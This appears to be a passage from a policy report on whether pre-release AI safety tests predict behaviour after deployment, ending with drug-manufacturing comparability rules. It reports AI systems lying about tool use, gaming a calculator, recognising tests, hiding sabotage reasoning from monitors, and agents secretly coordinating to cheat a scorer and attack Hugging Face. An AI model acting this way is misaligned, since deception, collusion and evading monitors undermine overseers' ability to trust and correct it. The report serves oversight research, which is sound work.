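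Those figures are for the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword that would indicate the failure. The average error there was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The method also worked fairly well for a milder failure, in which ordinary system prompts might lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

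The forecasts reach at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to billions of queries, but checking that would be expensive. The line is fitted to only ten points, so an unlucky test set can change its slope. The larger problem is that the method requires the test queries to come from the same source as the later ones. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers, and a single new jailbreak could be far more effective than a line fitted to old ones would predict.

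### Replaying real conversations

Deployment Simulation, the method of Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, addresses the problem of unrepresentative prompts by taking them from real users. It works in five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
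3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Williams and colleagues studied the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or encouraging delusions, and nine mostly concern deceptive conduct, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished work.

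The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, well after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. Their timing protects against adjusting them to fit the outcomes, but it also means they were not available when OpenAI decided to release the model. The March forecasts did slightly worse on average than assuming that nothing would change, and their advantage over the Challenging Prompts test could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

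### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI stresses how well each method predicted the direction of change. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Counting the extremism ties as misses is fair, because a test that every model passes gives no warning of a rise. But extremism is so rare that the true direction of change also depends on a handful of conversations.

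Exact rates are harder to forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, gives a median error of 1.5 times, so the typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The range is wide, as these GPT-5.4 results show:

| Incidents per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
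|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and no one could have derived it from the old model's rate. The least accurate forecast was off by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

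A safety claim needs an upper limit on the failure rate, and 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low. Multiplying every forecast by four would have given a limit at or above the true rate in 19 categories, all except calculator hacking. But multiplying GPT-5.2's actual rates by four would also have worked in 19, all except extremism.

The weakness in that comparison also appears in the formal test, where the simulation did better than reusing the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories and did no better on average (*p* = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI's post compares the simulation with the alternatives only on the categories that changed a lot, which it reasonably calls the most important, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

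The simulation gave better rates than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues decline to call this result confirmatory, because they corrected two data errors after seeing the outcomes. Both errors had made their own method look better, and their openness is a reason to trust their other results.

They also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations to find out where the errors came from. A perfect simulation would reproduce the measured rates, so any gap comes from the simulation. Imperfect simulation caused most of the large errors, and without it the largest would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since used the method for GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. That is encouraging, but it doesn't include the error from users changing what they ask.

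OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6* (2026), welcomed the attention to real traffic but complained that many measurements were incompatible with those in earlier cards.

### What replayed conversations leave out

If the new model can run a laboratory robot or work alone for a day, people will ask it for things that do not appear in a sample of conversations with the old model. The sample also leaves out business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who have not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. Someone planning serious misuse has good reason to be in one of those groups. Rates also drift even when the model stays the same. For the typical category, they varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and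 the next, though changes to system prompts may explain part of that.

OpenAI says that the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 100 million messages would contain 500 incidents. A new kind of misbehaviour has to be more common than that to be discovered. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. For a 95% chance of catching all of the new kinds, if there are up to ten, each has to appear about 20 times on average, or once in 35,000 conversations. Something slightly rarer could happen 2,800 times in 100 million conversations and still fall below that threshold. The simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is the only example of a new kind of misbehaviour, and it was fairly common.

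A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Developers can look for such failures with targeted attacks before release. Otherwise, they have to watch for them afterwards, much as drug regulators watch for side effects too rare to appear in trials. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model is used with tools, which takes significant computing power.

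Tool use is also the hardest thing to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and websites as they were at the time, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, the code from that time, a database of past responses, and read-only access to network services. At first, a GPT-5.4-based judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With these resources, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The result is impressive, but a judge built on the same model as the simulator may miss the simulator's mistakes, and all 120,000 tasks came from OpenAI staff.

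OpenAI designed the method, ran it on its own models and graded the answers with GPT-5. The forecast and the measured outcome both depend on the same graders, so a fault they cannot detect would be missing from both, and the forecast would look accurate. Some graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to identify its intentions. Outsiders can't repeat the work on the private data, so Williams and colleagues also tested the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from the public data were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for the private data, and they identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. This is accurate enough for a rough independent check, but not to settle a dispute with the developer.

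### Models that recognise tests

Test recognition can make identical weights behave differently in a test and in use. An exam-style question or an implausibly convenient chance to cheat may give the test away to the model. Suppose it misbehaves 0.1% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 2% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of test scenarios, the measured rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.12%.

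If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use is

0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% ≈ 1.9%,

about 16 times higher. More trials of the same kind would only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

The invented recognition rates are close to real ones. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each type of standard evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were informally testing the model or doing homework.

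A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about tests unprompted, so Williams and colleagues checked the model's written reasoning for metagaming, which is reasoning about graders or oversight outside the task itself. Metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of transcripts from alignment tests but in only 0.12% of real conversations. The model explicitly stated that it was undergoing an alignment test in 1.2% to 27% of the test transcripts and 0.018% of real conversations. Rates in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates on every measure, which strongly supports the method.

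None of these figures measures how much the model's behaviour changes. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that current models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. OpenAI notes that metagaming is not harmful by itself, but that a model could not evade monitoring without it.

Newer models seem to metagame more. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI found more metagaming by GPT-5.6 Sol than by GPT-5.5 in tests and training, and AISI found signs that Sol anticipated how others might monitor it. When Sol continued an act of sabotage in AISI's tests, 76% of the time it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it. Written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

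Recognizing a test need not make a model look better. A model that takes a simulated company for a game may attack it more readily than it would attack a real one. For capability claims, the danger is that a model deliberately does badly. Replaying real conversations helps mainly with testing everyday conduct, because few of them give the model a chance to do something catastrophic. Tests that do are much harder to disguise.

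### Agents in groups

All the calculations so far assume that each conversation is independent of the others. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking test. OpenAI says it intends to keep agents isolated from one another in most of its training and testing. But about 1,200 of these agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

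Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they cooperated to find a way to cheat the automatic scorer. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others, and the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. As its computing budget ran down, one agent handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources (Axios, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026). The successor then assigned jobs across the group. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it.

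This affects capability claims most directly, because a group of copies may manage something that a test showed one agent could not do. It also affects propensity claims, because an agent's choices depended partly on what the others had posted. One agent is enough to start a group. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a shared channel, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86%. That agent can then recruit others. If each member brings in 0.5 others on average, the average group has 2 agents, including the first. At 0.9 the average is 10, and above 1 the group can keep growing until no agents are left to recruit.

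The incident can't be used to estimate a failure rate for any product. It happened inside a test, and the agents included an unreleased OpenAI model as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and let OpenAI remove non-public information, though they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. The basic finding that supposedly separate agents cooperated does not depend on the finer details.

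A developer whose customers will run many agents on shared systems would need to test agents in groups, and each group counts as one trial. If 30 groups of 100 agents cause no trouble, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% per group by the rule of three, even though 3,000 agents took part.

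## What developers disclose and what rules require when a model changes

Only the developer knows for certain whether the model it tested is the one now in use. Everyone else depends on what the developer publishes, mainly the system card at launch and any notices of later changes. Some laws and company policies call for new tests or reports after a change, but most let the developer decide which changes require them.

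### How system cards name the tested version

Several developers now state that they tested the version they released. The Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, compared the safety testing of eight companies in November 2025. For biological and chemical risks, it recorded that the final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 used the released version. It recorded no such statement for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Meta's Llama 4. xAI reported results from a "near-final" checkpoint for Grok 4 Fast but from the deployed checkpoint for Grok 4.20.

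To use such a statement, a customer needs to know which model on sale it refers to. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but programmers can request the model by dated names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall point out that nothing in the card connects the two sets of names. Google used similarly broad names in its Gemini 3 Pro card. Anthropic comes closest to naming an exact version. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each of its full model names has referred to one fixed snapshot, and in the Opus 4.7 card it stated that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot.

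OpenAI warned in the o1 card that production results might vary slightly. The card's *Scope of testing* section lists the reasons as "system updates, final parameters, system prompt, and other factors", which cover both the weights and the configuration.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the scores of older models used for comparison may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. Suppose an older model scored 90% at launch and 94% after an update, and the new model scores 95%. The new card would show a gain of 1 point, although the new model is 5 points ahead of the one described in the old card. Using the latest version is fair to someone choosing between today's products, but it makes the two cards hard to compare.

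Sometimes one name covers two models at once. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT and kept the July version in Codex, its programming tool, and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two by month and gives new results for the August version. OpenAI ran the capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, to look for an upper bound, and the safety tests at the lowest settings, which account for the vast majority of use. It gave the August version the same risk ratings as the July one.

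This is far better than an undisclosed update, but it doesn't show how the two models called GPT-5.6 Sol differ. OpenAI compares the August version's safety and health results with those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT, so ChatGPT users can see what changed for them. On a self-harm test with simulated users, for instance, August Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI saw no matching increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model online, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Readers can't tell from the comparison with GPT-5.5 Instant whether July Sol had the same weakness.

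Two names can also refer to one set of weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to R&D World, but general users get Fable, which sends flagged questions about life-science research to Opus 5. A test of the weights without safeguards therefore applies to both products, but a test of Fable's routing provides no evidence about Mythos.

Updates now come quickly enough that a single card can't describe a product for long. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a separate Luna addendum dated 29 October. In the Astra card's change log, OpenAI recorded that it had corrected health scores from a misconfigured test and added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The log records changes to the card, so the lack of an entry doesn't prove that the model stayed the same.

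Outside testers can also label versions. In a report on one unreleased model, SecureBio says it tested the more recent of two checkpoints, which it calls "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2". The label distinguishes the two checkpoints, but only the developer can say whether either was the version released.

### STREAM's rule on versions

Criterion 3(i) of *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to disclose whether the tested version and its safeguards matched the deployed ones, and to label each evaluation with the version used. A developer that tested only versions other than the deployed one can still get full credit if it estimates the difference in capability.

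The standard illustrates this with an invented model, Apex 2.7. The model's developer lists a near-final version without safety measures and a final version with them, gives each a timestamp, and states that the final version is identical to the public release. A few lines like these would have prevented most of the confusion over o1.

Estimating a difference in capability is harder, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts almost any reasonable method because no established one exists. A developer can run both versions on a benchmark where scores can still rise, or describe, even briefly and qualitatively, how their training differed and what effect that may have had. OpenAI's revised o1 card would probably qualify, although it gave no figure for the effect of the later training. So a developer can earn full credit without publishing enough for anyone to judge whether a capability claim still holds.

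Comparing checkpoints requires a benchmark with room for improvement. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that o3 and o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder form in which the model must find every correct answer. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, o3 scored 44% on that form and o1 scored 35%. The easier test may have been close to its ceiling. A developer that compared two checkpoints on such a test could conclude that a month of extra training had made no difference.

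*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* also grades the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the whole standard. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one evaluation and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any evaluation, and Google at most 5 of 19. The criteria range from sample questions to human baselines, so a low total doesn't mean a developer failed to name the model version it tested.

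None of the three cards fully described how testers drew out the model's abilities, including prompts, tools and computing limits. Readers need those details to compare the test configuration with the product, even if a card names the exact weights.

The grading was fairly careful. Two analysts scored most of the evaluations separately, three people settled the disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. But the sample was only three cards from spring 2025, all published before the standard existed and all from companies that were unusually open at the time. The results show what those cards left out, but not whether developers have since improved. The standard also applies only to benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, and a grade for a card at launch doesn't cover later changes to the model.

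### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall tried to measure what outsiders can learn about those later changes. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change notices and the link between safety tests and the models on sale. One rater applied it to nine developers, using public documents and ordinary API access, and collected more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Nobody scored the developers a second time, so we don't know how closely two raters would agree.

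The average score was 16.4 out of a possible 37. OpenAI came first with 23 and Meta last with 8. These totals are a poor guide to whether test results transfer, because they also reward things like long notice before a model's retirement. OpenAI came top without a single point for naming the exact version it evaluated, and Cohere came second although its terms of use forbid benchmarking. The individual answers are more informative:

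| What the rater found in public | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Figures from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request a fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the version behind each general name | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes flagged in change notices | 2 of 9 |
| The exact version evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

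Anthropic is the one partial success because it names the released snapshot, but customers must trust that the API serves that snapshot. None of the nine developers gives outsiders a way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind a reply match those it tested.

Most developers announce new models more reliably than changes to existing ones. Eight of the nine keep a public changelog, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how an existing model behaves. Developers can also reassign a general name from one model to another. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a programmer whose code never changed would have used a series of different models. DeepSeek published notes on these releases, but users of an app built on deepseek-chat would have had no reason to read them.

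The model version behind a chatbot is even harder to identify. Seven of the developers run both a chatbot and an API, and none discloses which dated version its chatbot uses. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog. A regulator who finds a fault in a chatbot therefore can't tell from these disclosures whether apps built on the API share it.

Hosting companies add further variation. Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have, so a test of one service may give the wrong refusal rate for the other. Hosts also keep models for different lengths of time. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Any problem found during that period would still have mattered to Amazon's customers.

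Outsiders could gather some evidence with statistical identity tests, which compare two sets of answers. But Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or might be read that way. Cohere bans it outright, and the other five forbid using their services to build competing products. Counting all six as restrictive is a strict reading, but testers do face a risk. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in July 2025 under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing.

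They also argue that developers could link their tests to their products if they chose to. They cite Replicate, a hosting company that identifies each deployed version by a content hash. A hash is a string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. Replicate keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who notes the hash can request the same version later.

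This is good evidence that a company can keep fixed, identifiable versions of its models, but weaker evidence that outsiders could verify what a closed developer serves. A customer who sees only a hash and some replies must still trust that the company ran the matching file, and the hash may not cover a filter or prompt that the company adds elsewhere. An inspector with access to the servers could check both the file and any such additions. Similarly, under STREAM, a developer can have an independent body review and vouch for details that are too sensitive to publish.

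A study of public documents can't show what companies know internally. A developer that scored zero may have exact records of what it tested and shipped, and may have shared them with a government. A low score also isn't evidence that the company has changed a model in secret.

### What the law requires after a change

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, under which they send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They must update the report if they have reason to think that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. The Code's examples of such changes include further post-training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use. If developers make such a change on purpose, they must complete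 the new assessment before releasing the change.

These duties therefore reach well beyond new weights. Their weakness is the word "materially", because the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. Abraham and Bucknall complain that rules of this kind rarely tie such words to any measurable behaviour. A developer might decide in good faith that a revised classifier or lower numerical precision is immaterial, and so never run the test that would have shown otherwise. Because the model reports go to the AI Office, the public may not hear of a change even when the duty applies. The duties took effect in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines.

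Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

Very few modifications come near that figure. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can take a tiny fraction of it, and a new system prompt needs no training. The threshold works for deciding who counts as the maker of a model, but it is a poor guide to whether old safety results still hold. When a developer trains its own model further, the Code's rules on updates apply whether or not the training reaches the threshold.

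California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial enough to report. Two companies could therefore make the same change, disagree about whether it must be reported, and both comply.

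SB 53's reporting duty also applies to models, so a change to a classifier or a router probably doesn't trigger it if the weights stay the same. The law separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knowingly presented an early checkpoint's results as the released model's could violate that rule, even if the late training was too slight to count as a substantial modification.

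Fines can reach $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law and is likely to leave developers much the same discretion. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What companies have promised

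These laws rely on company frameworks, so their wording matters. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. A regulator would struggle to show that a company had broken such a vague promise. Some companies had also weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation.

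OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers new frontier models, significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, and incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. OpenAI can discover such an increase only by testing, so this last commitment works only if the company runs at least some capability tests on every update. Google DeepMind's framework, revised in September 2025, calls for another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

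Both companies require new tests mainly when a model becomes more capable. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would not obviously have met either company's condition, since it made the model behave worse without making it more capable. A company could also loosen a classifier without new tests if it regards the change as routine. OpenAI's clause on deployment conditions might cover a large change of that kind, but OpenAI decides which changes are significant.

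Anthropic formerly required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power combined with improvements in training methods) or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Since rewriting its framework in February 2026, it has relied more on risk reports published every three to six months. A regular schedule can catch gradual changes that never cross a threshold, but a minor update released just after one report could go unexamined until the next.

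### Triggers based on behaviour

Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty:

- **Capability:** The developer must repeat the full evaluation if a model's benchmark scores shift by more than a set amount, if its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts, or if it gains a dangerous ability it lacked before.
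- **Drift:** The developer must update its documentation if the model's answers to a large set of prompts move further than a set distance from its earlier answers.
- **Component:** The developer must log and disclose, within a fixed time, any change to system prompts, classifiers, retrieval systems, routing, tools, computing budgets or tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens).

The component trigger would close the largest gap in the existing rules. For example, it would have applied to the change in Grok's system prompt in May 2025, regardless of the new prompt's effect. It would not cover a host that switched from 16-bit to 4-bit weights, because numerical precision isn't on the list. The host would have a duty only if the switch changed the model's scores or answers enough to meet one of the other triggers.

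The same would be true of new weights. A capability trigger based on OpenAI's launch tests would have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update, just as the tests did. A drift trigger might have detected it if enough of the prompts came from users seeking approval. Even then, OpenAI would only have had to update its documentation, which is a mild requirement given that the model encouraged bad decisions.

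Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds as illustrations and leave the exact numbers to regulators. Regulators would also have to choose which earlier version each update is compared with. Suppose a 5-point fall in refusals requires a full evaluation, and a developer ships six updates that each lower refusals by 2 points. If the developer compares each update with the previous one, no update requires a full evaluation, even though refusals fall by 12 points in total. If it compares each update with the last version it fully evaluated, the third update requires one.

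Developers would probably resist these requirements, which would cost them money and limit their freedom to adjust products quickly. Abraham and Bucknall reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes and repeating evaluations. They claim only that such duties can exist in fast-changing industries, not that AI poses the same risks.

Abraham and Bucknall also concede that developers could game any fixed threshold. If the decision to require a full evaluation depends on a known set of 500 prompts, a developer can train its model to keep refusing those prompts while it becomes laxer on everything else. It might also do so by accident, by rejecting every draft update that sets off the trigger and shipping the first one that doesn't. Regulators could change the prompts regularly or let approved outsiders test with secret ones, which Abraham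 and Bucknall expect would reduce the problem but not end it. Secret prompts also make it harder for the public to check that a trigger was applied fairly. The component trigger is less vulnerable to gaming because it depends on what the developer changed, not on a score, but it works only if the developer reports its changes honestly.

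## How drug regulators compare batches made by different processes

Drug companies face a similar transfer problem when they show in clinical trials that a medicine is safe and effective, then sell later batches that often come from a different process. Repeating the trials after every change would take years, so regulators let companies compare the old and new products, mostly in the laboratory. Regulators expect new trials only if that comparison leaves serious doubt about the new product's safety or effectiveness.

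### Why commercial batches differ from trial batches

A company needs far more of a medicine to supply a national market than to run a trial, so it moves to bigger equipment, often in another factory and with different suppliers of raw materials. The change in size alone can alter the process. If a tank becomes ten times as tall and wide, its volume grows a thousandfold but its wall area only a hundredfold, so each litre has a tenth as much wall through which to lose heat. Stirring and oxygen supply change too.

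These differences matter more for proteins grown in living cells than for simple chemicals. Aspirin has 21 atoms, and a chemist can confirm that two batches contain the same molecule. An antibody has about 20,000 atoms and must fold correctly. The cells that make it also attach sugar chains in varying patterns, so every batch is a mixture of slightly different versions. A new buffer or a longer wait between steps can alter the protein in ways that laboratory tests may miss, and a patient's immune system may react to the altered protein. With a simple chemical, the usual worry is that the tablet will release its active ingredient too fast or too slowly.

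### The comparability exercise for proteins

The main guideline for proteins is Q5E, which regulators and industry from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on in 2004 through the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both published it the next year. Under EMA's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005), the old and new products must be "highly similar" but need not be identical, and existing knowledge must be "sufficiently predictive to ensure that any differences in quality attributes have no adverse impact" on safety or efficacy. The standard therefore depends on what the company knows about its product as well as on what it measures, so two products with nearly the same results could still fail if nobody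 knows how the remaining difference affects patients.

FDA's *Q5E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005) covers process changes by a single manufacturer that can purify and characterise the protein well and can directly test the product made before and after the change. It is advisory, and companies may use any other approach that satisfies the law.

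The comparison starts with a side-by-side description of the two processes. Suppose a company moves production of an antibody from 2,000-litre tanks to 10,000-litre ones. It lists the new tank, the new stirring speed and any new controls, then assesses the foreseeable effects. Cells under more stress might break open and release more of their own proteins, and the unchanged purification steps might fail to remove the extra. The company therefore has to consider the steps after the one it changed, and justify leaving any of them out of the assessment.

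Next, it decides which quality attributes the change could affect and what results would count as highly similar. It sets these criteria before comparing the products, because anyone who sees the results first can choose limits to fit them.

The company then tests material from before and after the change, at the production stage most likely to reveal a difference. It looks at the protein's structure, biological activity and purity, and for antibodies also at how they bind. One method may not be enough for some attributes, so the company might measure molecular weight, for example, by two methods based on different physical principles, in case one misses a change that the other detects. A biological assay, which measures what the protein does to cells or other molecules, can give indirect evidence that the protein has folded correctly. But such assays vary considerably from run to run, and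 one with an error of 20% could easily miss a 10% loss of potency.

The tests that a company runs before releasing each batch are generally too narrow for this comparison, because the company chose them to confirm routine quality. Suppose the release limit for clumped protein is 5%, the old batches contained 1.0% to 1.4%, and a new batch contains 3%. The new batch is within the limit, but a result so far outside the historical trend may warrant further study. Also, if the cells release different proteins under the new process, a test designed for the old proteins may not detect them, and the company has to modify the test or develop another.

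Stability studies can find differences that all these tests miss. A trace of a protein-cutting enzyme might be too small to measure directly but still degrade the product over months of storage. Companies can store both products under heat or other stress to see sooner whether the two degrade differently. Where a change might affect stability, companies should also start studies at the normal storage temperature, which take as long as the product's shelf life.

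Finally, the company checks that its process controls work at least as well as before. It revalidates the altered steps by documenting evidence that the process will consistently make a product that meets its specifications. For approved medicines, this generally includes data from batches made at commercial scale. Q5E specifies only "an appropriate number" of batches. Three good batches in a row would, on their own, be consistent with a failure rate as high as 63% (at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63). Regulators can accept so few because they also have evidence about why the process works, such as experiments showing how much virus or stray DNA each purification step removes.

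Q5E also asks manufacturers to check historical data for drift across a series of small changes. It recommends a thorough description of the material used in the pivotal trials (the ones that support approval) as a useful reference point, but does not set a single baseline for every later comparison.

### The possible outcomes

Q5E lists five outcomes:

| What the company finds | What follows |
|---|---|
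| The products are highly similar, and it foresees no harm | They are comparable |
| They appear highly similar, but the tests cannot detect all the differences that matter | It should consider more laboratory tests, or animal or clinical studies |
| They appear highly similar apart from some differences, and experience and data justify expecting no harm | They are comparable |
| They appear highly similar apart from some differences, and it cannot exclude harm | It should consider animal or clinical studies |
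| They differ too much to be highly similar | They are not comparable, and the guideline does not apply |

The second and fourth outcomes call for different remedies. If the tests were too crude, better tests may settle the question. If the company has found a difference but doesn't know how it affects patients, measuring the difference more precisely probably won't help, so the company has to study its effects. For instance, a company that finds more of one sugar pattern on its antibody might need to give both versions to volunteers and compare how long each stays in the blood.

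Q5E calls this kind of work a comparability bridging study. It may be far smaller than the original trials because it is meant to connect the new product to existing evidence. Depending on what is in doubt, the company might measure blood levels, biological effects, immune reactions or, more rarely, clinical benefit. The case for a study is stronger if the protein resembles one the body makes, if patients will take it for years, or if small changes in dose have large effects. The same difference can matter more for one group of patients than for another, so the company may need to consider each approved use separately.

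An improvement can also make two products non-comparable. If the new process gives a purer product that seems significantly safer or more effective, the old evidence no longer describes it well. Regulators may still accept the new product, and Q5E advises the company to consult them.

### Changes during development

The amount of evidence a company needs depends on which tests it has yet to run. If it changes the process before any animal studies, comparability is hardly an issue, because all the later studies will use the new product. In early trials, the comparison can be fairly limited. But the company knows less about its product at that stage, and its laboratory methods may not be developed enough to establish comparability on their own. If they aren't, it may need a bridging study.

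A company that changes its manufacturing process shortly before its pivotal trials can run those trials on the new product. It then needs to compare the old and new products mainly so it can keep using its earlier animal and human data. If it changes the process after the pivotal trials and plans no further trials, the comparison has to be as thorough as for a medicine already on sale, because there will be no later trial to reveal a mistake.

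### Graded rules for tablets

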